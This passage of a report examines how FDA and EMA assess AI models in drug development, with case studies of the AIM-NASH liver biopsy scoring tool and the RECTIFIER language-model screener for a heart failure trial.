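More cases would narrow the interval, but the sponsor can't produce life-threatening reactions on purpose. Hussein Ezzeldin, a policy adviser in FDA's drug centre, said at a June 2026 conference that AI models are good at finding patterns but "not good at finding rare events" (quoted by Eglovitch). The sponsor could safely get more evidence in one way by running the model in another trial while everyone still stays in hospital, and comparing its predictions with what happens. The "la Caixa" Foundation did much the same in 2022, when it ran its screen without acting on the results. The sponsor would also have to show that the people in the test data resemble those in the new trial. If the new participants are older or sicker, the model may do worse than it did in the test, a problem that FDA calls *data drift*.

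The manufacturer of Drug B has an easier task, because it can make as many faulty vials as it needs. It could fill several hundred vials to known volumes, many of them just inside or just outside the limits, and count the faulty vials the model misses and the good ones it rejects. The FDA also wants to know the accuracy of the reference method, which here might be weighing the vials. The test vials should come from batches that the developers did not use for training.

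Drug A's model is used only until the trial ends, but Drug B's may run for years, during which the manufacturer may change the glass, the lighting or the model itself. FDA therefore recommends *life cycle maintenance*, or monitoring the model's performance and deciding in advance what would trigger a new test. The detailed plan belongs in the factory's quality system, with a summary in the marketing application. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) notes that a changed model may need a new assessment.

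The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff before they begin. A developer can also ask the agency to qualify a tool for a defined use in drug development. The FDA has qualified AIM-NASH, for example, which helps score liver biopsies.

### Carrying out the plan and judging the result

In Step 5 the company carries out the plan. In Step 6 it writes a *credibility assessment report*, which gives the results and explains any departure from the plan. For example, a company that planned to test its model on one trial but used another would have to report the switch, so it could not quietly choose the test with the best result. Some reports go to the FDA with the submission, while others stay with the company until an inspector asks for them.

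Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. FDA lists five remedies for cases where it or the company finds the evidence too weak for the model risk. For Drug A, the sponsor could reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as by sending people home only if a blood test some hours after the dose is also normal. It could test the model more rigorously or train it on more data. It could add controls that limit the harm, such as a wearable monitor and a nurse's phone call during the night. It could also try a different kind of model. Finally, it could narrow this use of the model, or give it up and keep everyone in hospital as before. Keeping everyone in hospital takes money and the participants' time but puts nobody in danger, so FDA has little reason to accept weak evidence.

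A sponsor might also try to reduce the model's influence by having a doctor confirm each decision. This works only if the doctor's judgement is independent. A doctor who reads "low risk" before examining the patient may agree by default, as the reviewers in the "la Caixa" pilot feared they might, and the model's influence would then be no lower. FDA partly anticipates this problem. When a person is part of the process, it wants the sponsor to test the person and the model together, not the model alone.

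None of the seven steps moves responsibility to the firm that developed the model. A drug manufacturer's quality control unit remains ultimately responsible for the quality of the drug, whatever software it uses. Sponsors also keep their existing legal duties, such as reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale.

### What the scope clause means for drafts

The FDA's guidance does not cover two uses of AI. The first is drug discovery, presumably because laboratory and human studies will later test any molecule that a model proposes. The second is "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only when these uses do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

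This condition makes the clause harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a model drafts the safety part of a Clinical Summary and leaves out several cases of liver injury. The omission could affect patient safety, so read literally, the exclusion would not cover this draft. But the company would discover the omission only by checking the draft, and it has to decide whether to follow the seven steps before it does that. Since FDA names drafting as an example, it presumably considers the ordinary case harmless because it assumes that people at the company will compare the text with the study reports.

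A more practical dividing line is whether the model creates evidence or only reports it. A model that turns a table of side effects into a paragraph adds no data, and a reviewer can check the paragraph against the table. But if a model reads patients' records and decides which side effects the drug caused, it produces the data in the table, and everything later in the package depends on its decisions. The seven steps should apply to the second model even if the company calls the whole job "writing the safety section". FDA doesn't draw the line in these words, but it fits the guidance's stated purpose of covering models that produce information or data. The agency encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

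FDA has set no separate standard for AI drafts that fall outside the guidance. The company is as responsible for a summary written by a model as for one written by an employee, and the guidance doesn't specify how thoroughly someone must check it. FDA has been more explicit about manufacturing documents since a warning letter of April 2026, and requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear whatever a model drafts, as National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) explains.

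A company may therefore have to write a long report on a model that checks vials, even though a second measurement backs up its results, while a model that condenses thousands of pages into the summary FDA's reviewers read first may need no report. This difference makes sense only if people check the summary well.

### Ten principles shared with Europe

In January 2026 FDA and EMA issued ten common principles for AI in drug development. Two of them, on context of use and model risk, match FDA's Steps 2 and 3. EMA lists eight others, which call for:

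- human-centric design
- adherence to legal, technical and scientific standards
- expertise in both the technology and the subject
- traceable data and documented decisions
- sound model design and software engineering
- performance tests of the complete system, including the people who use it
- monitoring and re-evaluation over time
- plain-language information for users and patients

The call for plain language goes further than FDA's draft, which deals mainly with what companies should tell the agency. Participants in the trial of Drug A would presumably need to be told that a model was used to select them for home monitoring, and how often the model was wrong.

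Each principle is at most a few sentences long, with no procedure or worked example, so the principles can't help the sponsor of Drug A decide whether catching 19 of 20 reactions is enough. They are useful mainly because a company applying in both the United States and the European Union can expect similar questions from the two regulators. Commenters on FDA's 2023 discussion paper had asked for such harmonisation, according to FDA slides.

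The principles also have a slightly different scope from the draft guidance. They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, and do not mention an exception for drafting. A model that writes a summary of several study reports is arguably analysing evidence, so the principles may apply to some drafts that the seven steps leave out.

### Examining a model like a clinician

FDA's seven steps suit a model with fixed inputs and a simple output, such as a risk group or a fill volume. Users can ask a generative model almost any question, and its answer to the same question may change from one time to the next. FDA's device centre discussed this problem in an August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't apply to evidence in drug applications. But drug companies also use generative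 models and face the same difficulty in testing them.

The device centre thinks it impractical to test every input that such a device might meet, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It compares the devices to doctors, who get a licence after examinations and supervised practice although nobody has tested them on every possible case. A device would go through two similar stages. In *benchmarking*, the developer would give it standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. In *clinical confirmation*, the developer would show that it works under real or realistic conditions. The developer could run the device on past patients' data, have actors play patients, or use *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it, much like the silent trial suggested for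 Drug A. Some devices would need a full prospective study.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who passes a hard examination also knows easier material, but a model may answer difficult questions and still fail when someone rewords a simple one. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. And a flaw in a popular device affects every hospital that uses it, whereas a poor doctor affects only the hospital that hires her. One advantage of models is that a developer can test them on 50,000 cases and repeat each case ten times, which would expose inconsistent answers. The proposal is therefore most convincing if developers test models on more questions than a human candidate could answer.

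Like the drug guidance, the paper rates risk on two scales. One is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The other is the device's activity, which ranges from giving information, through recommending or taking an action under supervision, to acting on its own. Covington calls the scheme conceptually similar to the matrix for drugs, but activity and influence can differ. A model that only reports a risk score ranks low on activity, yet its influence is high if the score is the doctor's only evidence.

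In its 2025 guidance, FDA asks a company that builds on a pre-trained model to specify what data the developer used and how it built the model. A company that uses a commercial language model often cannot find this out. For devices, FDA also suggests in the paper that developers of such models could voluntarily file the information with the agency. Device companies could then refer to the file in their submissions, with the developer's permission. This could help drug companies too if FDA extended it to them.

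FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants FDA to refine them and use them to set expectations for evidence. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory consultant, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should decide in advance what counts as a pass when a device's outputs vary. She also doubts that the device centre will accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because it has offered this exchange before and then been reluctant to make it. The head of FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative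 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but Covington thinks the guidance could take months or years.

### Industry's objections to the drug guidance

Drug companies want the 2025 guidance to be more specific. Anindita Saha, an FDA official, said in June 2026 that the agency had "heard loud and clear" that industry wants practical examples. Asked whether FDA would publish information about the 1,000 submissions it had received, she said some of it was confidential and the agency was looking for the best way to share the rest, Eglovitch reports. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish a company's file, but FDA could still invent more examples or extend the Drug A and Drug B examples beyond Step 3. A sample plan with test sizes and pass marks would answer most of the questions the guidance leaves open.

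The FDA left out such details on purpose, according to Tala Fakhouri, who wrote AI policy in its drug centre until 2025 and now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, quotes her as saying that the guidance was meant to be flexible but companies read it in the most conservative way possible. She now urges her former colleagues to publish more use cases. Parexel would benefit from clearer and lighter requirements, but she also criticises the industry that pays her. If companies are as cautious as she says, they might treat any published example as the minimum for everyone.

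Fakhouri's main example concerns older rules. A company can use Anthropic's model Claude to convert its statistical code from one programming language to another. But under an FDA document last updated in 2002, companies should validate such software by showing that it works the same way each time, which traditionally meant taking a screenshot of every click. Fakhouri considers this impossible for a tool whose output varies, yet companies' lawyers often insist on it in case an inspector asks. Her objection is convincing here because the company has a much better check. It can run the old and new code on the same data and compare the results, regardless of how Claude produced the new code. The FDA's device centre has moved to a more flexible, risk-based approach, but the drug and biologics centres had not done so by July 2026.

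Companies also worry that inspectors will demand more than the guidance requires. Fakhouri says that inspectors and reviewers do not always follow the same policy and that some FDA divisions are more cautious than others. The office responsible for inspections helped write the 2025 guidance, and its inspectors received training on it, which should reduce the problem. But the FDA has since closed the office that spread new policies among its drug reviewers, and has lost many experienced staff who might have been confident enough to accept an unusual approach.

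Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which she called very slow for AI. The delay matters less for the seven steps than it would for rules about particular products, because a company can rate influence and consequence the same way for a simple statistical model and the newest language model. The tests in Step 4 are more affected, since companies still need to know how FDA wants them to measure a model that can give two different answers to the same question.

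## Scoring liver biopsies in drug trials

AIM-NASH, the first AI tool that FDA qualified for drug development, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, formerly called NASH. In this severe form of fatty liver disease, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death. The tool's developer, the Boston company PathAI, has since renamed it AIM-MASH AI Assist. The tool is easier to test than a generative model because it always gives the same scores for the same image.

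### Why trials need more consistent scores

A MASH trial uses biopsies to decide who may enter and, months later, whether the drug worked. A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores:

- fat (steatosis), from 0 to 3
- inflammation inside the liver's lobules, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
- scarring (fibrosis), from 0 for none to 4 for cirrhosis

The scores for the first three features add up to an activity score. Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, at least one point for each of those features, and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3. A patient usually counts as a success if fibrosis improves by at least one stage while activity gets no worse, or if the active disease disappears while fibrosis gets no worse. A one-point difference in scoring can therefore change whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a success.

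Pathologists often differ by a point. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called *weighted kappa*:

kappa = 1 − (average difference between two sets of scores) / (average difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 678 biopsies by Davison and colleagues. Kappa between pathologists was 0.61 for fat, 0.52 for ballooning, 0.48 for fibrosis and 0.33 for inflammation, and two pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. When pathologists scored inflammation a second time, the kappa with their own earlier scores was 0.23. The agency considers this study close to a worst case. Specialists in two other studies reached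 0.75 and 0.84 for fibrosis, but only about 0.45 for inflammation.

Such errors can hide a drug's effect even if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose fibrosis truly improves in 30% of patients on the drug and 15% on placebo. If pathologists recognise 70% of these improvements but wrongly report improvement in 20% of the other patients, the trial will show improvement in 35% of patients on the drug and 27.5% on placebo. The difference is half its true size, and the sponsor would need about five times as many patients to detect it reliably.

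### From slide to score

The trial's laboratory stains thin slices of the biopsy in two ways, one to show the cells and one to colour scar tissue, and scans the slides at high magnification. In the first of two stages, AIM-NASH uses image-recognition networks to label every pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, a type of fibrous tissue, or something else. The pathologist can display these labels as a coloured overlay on the slide. PathAI trained the networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists.

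In the second stage, another kind of network produces the four scores from the labelled regions and their arrangement. PathAI trained it on scores from ten pathologists, some of whom tended to score higher than others. During training, the network estimated each pathologist's usual deviation so that PathAI could leave it out of the final scores. For example, if one pathologist usually scored ballooning half a grade too high, that should not raise future patients' scores.

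Before a score counts, the trial's central pathologist checks that the sample is good enough, looks for signs of other diseases, and reviews the slide together with the model's scores. If her score for a feature is within one point of the model's, she accepts the model's score. If it differs by two points, she rejects the model's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists disagree, the central pathologist's score is final.

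### What the validation studies found

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two main validation studies run by PathAI. PathAI employees were among the authors, and the company selected the pathologists, so the evidence is not independent. However, EMA had discussed the plan with PathAI in 2021 and later questioned the results in detail. In both studies, the reference standard was the consensus of two expert liver pathologists, with a third to break ties.

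The first study tested the model without a pathologist's review on 607 biopsies from three drug trials. The model's scores for ballooning agreed with the consensus much better than individual pathologists' scores did (0.60 against 0.43). Agreement was about the same for inflammation and fibrosis. It was slightly worse for fat (0.68 against 0.72), but the difference was within the margin of 0.1 that EMA had accepted.

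PathAI also used about 150 of these biopsies to measure consistency. Running the model five times on the same images gave identical scores. When a laboratory rescanned the slides on the same scanner on three different days, 93–96% of the scores matched, depending on the feature. When three sites scanned the slides, each with its own operator and scanner, 85–91% matched. Two pathologists gave the same score 45–70% of the time, so the model was more consistent. But PathAI (2025) advertises the algorithm as "100% repeatable", which is true only for repeat runs on the same image. EMA advises sponsors to standardise staining and scanning as far as possible, particularly if a trial uses several laboratories.

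The second study tested the complete procedure on 1,501 biopsies, also from three trials. Six pathologists scored them with AIM-NASH and eight scored them without it. Each biopsy received at least three unassisted readings. PathAI also compared the model's own scores with the consensus.

| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
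| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

*Agreement with the expert consensus (weighted kappa)*

The tool improved agreement between pathologists on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which they disagree most. It made almost no difference for fat or fibrosis. The gain for inflammation also appeared on slides that the same pathologist had scored both with and without the tool, so it was not just due to better pathologists using it. Agreement also improved on two judgements that depend partly on these features: whether a patient met the usual activity criteria for entry (from 0.51 to 0.63) and whether the active disease had disappeared (from 0.37 to 0.53).

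The weakest results were for mild scarring. Pathologists separating stages 0 and 1 from the later stages had a kappa of 0.50 with the tool and 0.54 without it, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 0.1. Less than 1% of the biopsies were stage 0, because MASH trials mostly recruit sicker patients. AIM-NASH also labelled more biopsies as stage 2 or 3, the stages that many trials admit. Compared with unassisted pathologists, it correctly included about 9 percentage points more of the patients in those stages, but correctly excluded about 9 points fewer of the patients outside them. A sponsor using it would probably enrol more suitable patients, but also more whose scarring was too mild or too advanced.

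A kappa of 0.42 for inflammation still looks poor, partly because the reference standard is unreliable. In a 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues, two panels of three experts each scored 100 biopsies, and the kappa between the panels for inflammation was 0.46. Even an excellent model would therefore score well below 1 when compared with a panel.

Comparing AIM-NASH with individual pathologists also makes it look somewhat better than it should, because many trials already use panels of two or three. The tool is meant to replace such a panel with one pathologist and a model. EMA therefore asked PathAI to combine the unassisted readings into panel scores. These agreed with the reference slightly better than the assisted pathologists did, though the difference was within the margin. "Not much less accurate" than a panel would be closer to the evidence than PathAI's description of the tool, "as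 accurate as a consensus of pathologists". FDA (2025) claims only that assisted pathologists agreed with the consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The best argument for the tool is that one pathologist can use it to produce far more consistent scores, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Some evidence does not depend on pathologists' opinions. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) found that the model's measurements predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis went without their disease progressing. But these measurements were on a continuous scale, and regulators qualified the tool for the usual whole-number scores.

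PathAI also used the model, without pathologists, to rescore biopsies from completed trials. In a mid-stage trial of the drug resmetirom, the trial's pathologist had found a clear fall in activity in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. By the model's scores, the figures were 41% and 19%. The difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant with both sets of scores. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, the benefit was significant only with the model's scores. This doesn't prove that the model was right, because nobody knows how well pegbelfermin works. EMA was reassured that the model made some drug effects look larger and others smaller, which suggests that it is not systematically biased towards new drugs.

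### Qualification for use in many trials

A regulator that *qualifies* a method accepts it for a stated context of use in any company's trials. EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on the tool on 27 February 2025, and the news became public on 20 March, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool*. FDA qualified the tool on 8 December. The EMA committee can now treat evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when it assesses new MASH drugs, according to the VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*. PathAI says companies in the United States can use the tool in applications to test or sell a drug without another FDA review of it. FDA's seven-step test instead requires each sponsor to make the case for its own model.

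EMA agreed to a narrow context of use for AIM-NASH. The tool may help a single central pathologist select patients and measure biopsy-based outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is usable, look for additional findings, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The slides must be scanned on an Aperio AT2. EMA did not include assessing progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome, because PathAI had not designed the validation to test this.

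In its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* to FDA, PathAI originally proposed using the model's scores as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of directly measuring the benefit to patients. FDA instead qualified the tool as an aid and holds pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation." Hospitals cannot use the tool to diagnose patients.

### What happens when the model changes

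EMA qualified only the locked version of AIM-NASH, which does not learn from new biopsies. PathAI classifies proposed changes as minor or major. A major change, such as retraining the model on a substantial amount of new data, requires new validation and may require a new qualification.

Minor changes also create work, because EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. When applying to sell its drug, every sponsor that uses the tool must report all changes made since PathAI's submission. PathAI had already made three changes that it rated low-risk, and had tested two of them on a limited number of slides. EMA was concerned that small changes could add up, and recommends periodically considering whether the tool needs revalidation.

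If the model were updated during a trial and the new version gave slightly lower fibrosis scores, patients scored with the old version at the start and the new one at the end would seem to have improved. This would happen in both groups, but it would make the results harder to interpret. The sponsor can avoid this by keeping one version throughout or by rescoring all the stored images with the new one.

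A locked model's performance can still vary because the slides can change. In the first validation study, fibrosis scores were less consistent on slides from one trial, many of which were faded and several years old. A new staining method or a trial in patients with milder disease could have a similar effect. PathAI therefore plans to compare scores from new trials with those of expert panels and to collect extra cases of mild disease.

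### Can the pathologist still judge independently?

Delegating the scoring to the model is easy to defend in most respects. The model has a fixed task, giving four scores on scales that pathologists already used, and the sponsor knows which version produced them. PathAI could also compare the model with expert panels on hundreds of biopsies before anyone relied on it. The pathologist's power to overrule the model is the weakest part of the arrangement.

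The validation results suggest that the pathologist's review rarely changes the model's scores. Pathologists using the model agreed with the consensus about as well as the model did alone. On a smaller set of 79 biopsies, assisted pathologists also agreed with one another almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.91 to 1, while unassisted pairs sometimes did no better than chance on inflammation. Because the assisted pathologists all started from the same model's scores, their agreement mainly shows that they accepted those scores. Agreement among pathologists who had scored separately would be stronger evidence that the scores were right.

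The rules make this likely even if the pathologist forms her own opinion. Pathologists differed from the model by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in less than 2%, and only two-point differences lead to a rejection. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so a pathologist can never differ by two points from a model score of 1. She can reject a poor slide, but she cannot overturn that score. If the model gives a 0 and she sees a few ballooned cells, which would make it a 1, the model's score stands, and the patient may count as free of active disease although she thinks otherwise.

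EMA accepted the two-point rule because it is meant to reduce the influence of individual habits. If every pathologist could move each score by a point, much of the inconsistency the tool is supposed to remove would return. The procedure therefore favours consistency over independent judgement.

It is less clear how much the model's score also influences what the pathologist sees. In the first study, two unassisted pathologists gave different scores to 30–55% of biopsies, depending on the feature, while assisted pathologists differed from the model much less often. Automation bias could explain the gap. But the model was trained on many experts' scores, so a pathologist might differ from it less often than from another pathologist even without seeing its score. To separate the two explanations, PathAI would need to compare the scores pathologists record before seeing the model's score with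 those they give when they see the model's score first.

EMA advises sponsors to check whether a drug's measured effect changes when they use the model's scores instead of the human ones for slides where pathologists rejected the model's score. This is sensible but unlikely to reveal much, because pathologists reject so few scores. Errors they accept are a more serious risk. If a drug altered liver tissue in a way that the model misread, every pathologist in the trial might accept the same mistake, whereas the errors of pathologists working separately would partly cancel out. A sponsor could look for such errors by having experts score a random sample of biopsies from both groups without seeing the model's output. These scores would not need to replace the official ones, so the trial would keep the tool's consistency.

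## Screening patients for a heart failure trial

When a hospital uses a language model to search medical records for people who could join a trial, staff usually look only at the patients the model selects, whereas a pathologist who uses AIM-NASH looks at every slide the model scores. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared this way of screening patients with ordinary screening in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in February 2025.

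The hospital group was looking for patients for COPILOT-HF, a trial that compares two ways of improving heart failure patients' prescriptions through remote care. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. Before anyone contacts a patient, research staff *prescreen* them by reading their record to see whether they appear to meet the trial's criteria.

### How the model reads a record

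COPILOT-HF has 6 criteria that a patient must meet and 17 that rule a patient out. A database query can check 10 of these from coded data. The other 13, such as whether the patient has symptoms of heart failure or is having chemotherapy, depend on doctors' and nurses' notes. The average patient had 120 notes from the previous two years.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) describe RECTIFIER, the tool they built for this job. It splits the notes into passages of up to about 750 words. A small model converts each passage and each of the 13 questions into numbers, much as SPECTER2 did with the grant abstracts. For each question, the tool selects the three passages closest in meaning and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4, which answers yes or no. The tool also links every passage to the original note,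 so a person can look up the source.

The researchers tested RECTIFIER on past patients. An expert clinician answered the same questions without seeing the earlier answers, and judged 1,162 of 1,509 patients eligible. RECTIFIER recognised 92.3% of the eligible patients (its *sensitivity*) and correctly rejected 93.9% of the ineligible ones (its *specificity*). The research staff who normally do this work had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 83.6%.

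These results depended on asking each question separately. When the researchers combined the questions into two prompts, the cost fell from 10 cents to 2 cents per patient, but sensitivity fell to 73.7%. In this group of patients, the cheaper version would have missed about 300 eligible people instead of about 90.

### The randomised comparison

The test on past patients measured accuracy but not whether the tool helps a trial recruit. For the JAMA study, a database query first produced a list of possible candidates, and the researchers randomly assigned 4,476 of them to manual or AI-assisted screening. In the AI-assisted group, staff reviewed only the charts that RECTIFIER had marked as eligible, in an "abbreviated final review", according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*. Other staff,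 who did not know which method had found each patient, then phoned the eligible patients to invite them. The results come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

| | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
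| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |

The study's main measure was the time until staff found a patient eligible. At any given point, staff in the AI-assisted group were finding patients eligible at about 1.78 times the rate in the manual group. Both groups had the same fixed period, and the earlier test had found staff almost as sensitive as the model, so most of the gap probably arose because staff in the manual group worked more slowly and got through fewer charts before time ran out.

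Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said the tool could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on eligibility because only 54 people enrolled, so the true enrolment ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3. Unlu and two senior colleagues hold shares in AIwithCare, a company that Mass General Brigham researchers founded around the tool.

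In both groups, more than 90% of the eligible patients did not enroll. In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, which appeared in 2026 in ASCO AI in Oncology, Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center, describes a similar problem in cancer care. After a correct match, a doctor may still need hours to work out which tests the trial requires and whom to call, and doctors in community practices aren't paid for that time. He estimates that matching is about 20% of the problem.

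The savings on screening itself are also easy to overstate. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) compares RECTIFIER's cost of $0.11 per patient with an estimated $34.75 for traditional screening in a large late-stage trial. But the $0.11 covers only the use of the model, not the staff who review its selections or the experts who write and test the questions.

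### Why wrong selections do little harm

Prescreening is a good task to delegate to an AI model because the questions are fixed and a person can check most of the answers in the patient's record. If the model overlooks a patient's chemotherapy, staff can find it in the chart. If it selects the wrong patient, several people can catch the mistake before the patient joins the trial. Staff review the chart, somebody speaks to the patient, and in most trials a clinician makes a final check, which the researchers want to keep, according to Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility*.

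Some answers take more judgement. In one case, a doctor wrote that an older woman with obesity had a normal blood test and therefore did not have heart failure. Staff followed the note and ruled her out. RECTIFIER classified her as having heart failure, and the researchers agreed because the test is unreliable in people with obesity. They could not tell how GPT-4 reached its answer.

The patient's record is sometimes wrong. Aggarwal and Bhatt cite a survey of more than 22,000 patients in which 21% reported errors in their notes. A reviewer who compares the model's answer with a mistaken note will confirm the mistake, so the conversation with the patient is itself a useful check.

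### The patients nobody reviews

None of these checks helps an eligible patient whom the model rejects. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are eligible, using a model with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The model selects 90 eligible patients and 54 ineligible ones. Staff review these 144 charts and remove the 54. Nobody opens the other 856 charts, which include 10 eligible patients. To estimate how many eligible patients the model missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of the rejected charts. The sample would have to be large, since only about one rejected chart in 86 belongs to an eligible patient.

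People check the patients the model selects, so in the FDA's terms it has limited influence on who enters the trial. But it has high influence on who stays out, because nobody considers any other evidence about a patient it rejects.

Staff who screened patients manually in the accuracy test also missed about 10% of those eligible, and staff normally stop reading a chart at the first criterion that rules the patient out. But their mistakes tend to vary from person to person, while a model may misread every similar record in the same way at every hospital that uses it.

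Such misses can come to light when clinicians also look for patients themselves. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* (2026) describes a trial at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. The hospital used a database query, not a language model, to list 123 candidates, and staff confirmed 18 of them as eligible. Clinicians who were also looking for patients found three more. Without them, the hospital would have had no sign that the query missed at least one eligible patient in seven.

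If RECTIFIER rejects a patient because of chemotherapy, a reviewer can check the rejection by reading the three passages behind it instead of the whole chart. Rejections for lack of symptoms are harder to check, because evidence of symptoms may be in a passage that the tool did not retrieve.

Another option is to have the model refer the cases it cannot settle to people. Rosenthal (2025) describes a system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, that decided 61.9% of cases and referred the other 38.1% to people. In a test on the records of 731 patients, the combined process reached 98.4% sensitivity. This design catches mistakes in cases where the system is unsure, but people still don't see the patients it confidently rejects.

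### Who the missed patients are likely to be

A model can recognise heart failure symptoms only if somebody wrote them down. A patient who sees a cardiologist every month may have dozens of notes that mention breathlessness, while one who rarely sees a doctor may have none. Unlu and colleagues warn that errors could therefore be more common among people with poor access to care, and that bias in the notes could add to them. They did not investigate either possibility. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) cites earlier studies in which stigmatising language in notes varied with patients' race and ethnicity.

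Before the model read anything, the JAMA study limited its list to patients with a documented diagnosis of heart failure, a recent measurement of the heart's pumping strength, and a visit to a Mass General Brigham provider within the past 24 months. Neither method could therefore find people with undiagnosed heart failure.

Mass General Brigham found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients who enrolled through the two methods. This is weak reassurance, because a comparison of 35 people with 19 could detect only very large differences. It also provides little information about the patients whom the model wrongly rejected. To study them, the researchers would need an expert to review rejected charts from each demographic group and compare the model's sensitivity across groups.

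Massive Bio (2026), which sells trial matching, reports in a press release that its system was tested on 3,804 cancer patients and that no demographic group had a performance gap of more than 10 points. Its overall sensitivity was 84%. If the 10-point limit applies to sensitivity, the system could miss 11% of eligible patients in one group and 21% in another.

Evidence on language is scarcer. Developers have built and tested several leading matching systems mainly on English-language records, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026). That is a concern for hospitals that keep records in other languages, but it doesn't show whether patients who need an interpreter in an English-speaking hospital have shorter notes and a higher risk of rejection.

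Recruitment by clinicians can also be uneven. *Predicting therapeutic clinical trial enrollment for adult patients*, a study of people with brain tumours, found that clinicians discussed fewer trials with women, members of minorities and patients who preferred a language other than English. Using a model to answer the same screening questions for every patient could reduce this disparity, provided the notes are equally complete. In the safety-net hospital's trial, six of the eight enrolled patients were Hispanic, compared with 29% of the population the hospital drew on. Eight patients are too few to attribute this to the query, but automated screening evidently does not have to exclude minorities.

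### Newer trials and deployments

Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports a 2026 randomised evaluation that compared staff, a language model, and the two together on real records from 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer. Staff who used the model were somewhat more accurate than staff who worked alone (76.5% against 71.1%), but they took just as long, at about 37 minutes per chart. Automation bias limited the gains on some criteria.

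The two studies are compatible because the cancer researchers had staff review the charts with the model's help, whereas staff at Mass General Brigham skipped every chart the model rejected. Skipping those charts seems to account for most of the time saved at Mass General Brigham, but it also kept staff from finding wrong rejections.

In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health tested TrialGPT 2.0, which searches for trials that suit a given patient, while keeping the human search in place. From February to July 2026, the system and human reviewers searched separately for trials for 27 cancer patients at the University of Illinois, and a board of specialists chose from both lists. Trials that the usual process had missed made up 69% of the board's final recommendations. The number of patients with at least one recommended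 trial rose by 90.9%, which with 27 patients must mean from 11 to 21. The study counted recommendations, not enrolments. Running both searches can reveal trials that the model or the staff missed, but it saves little work. The reported 55% cut in screening time comes from a different part of the study, which used past cases.

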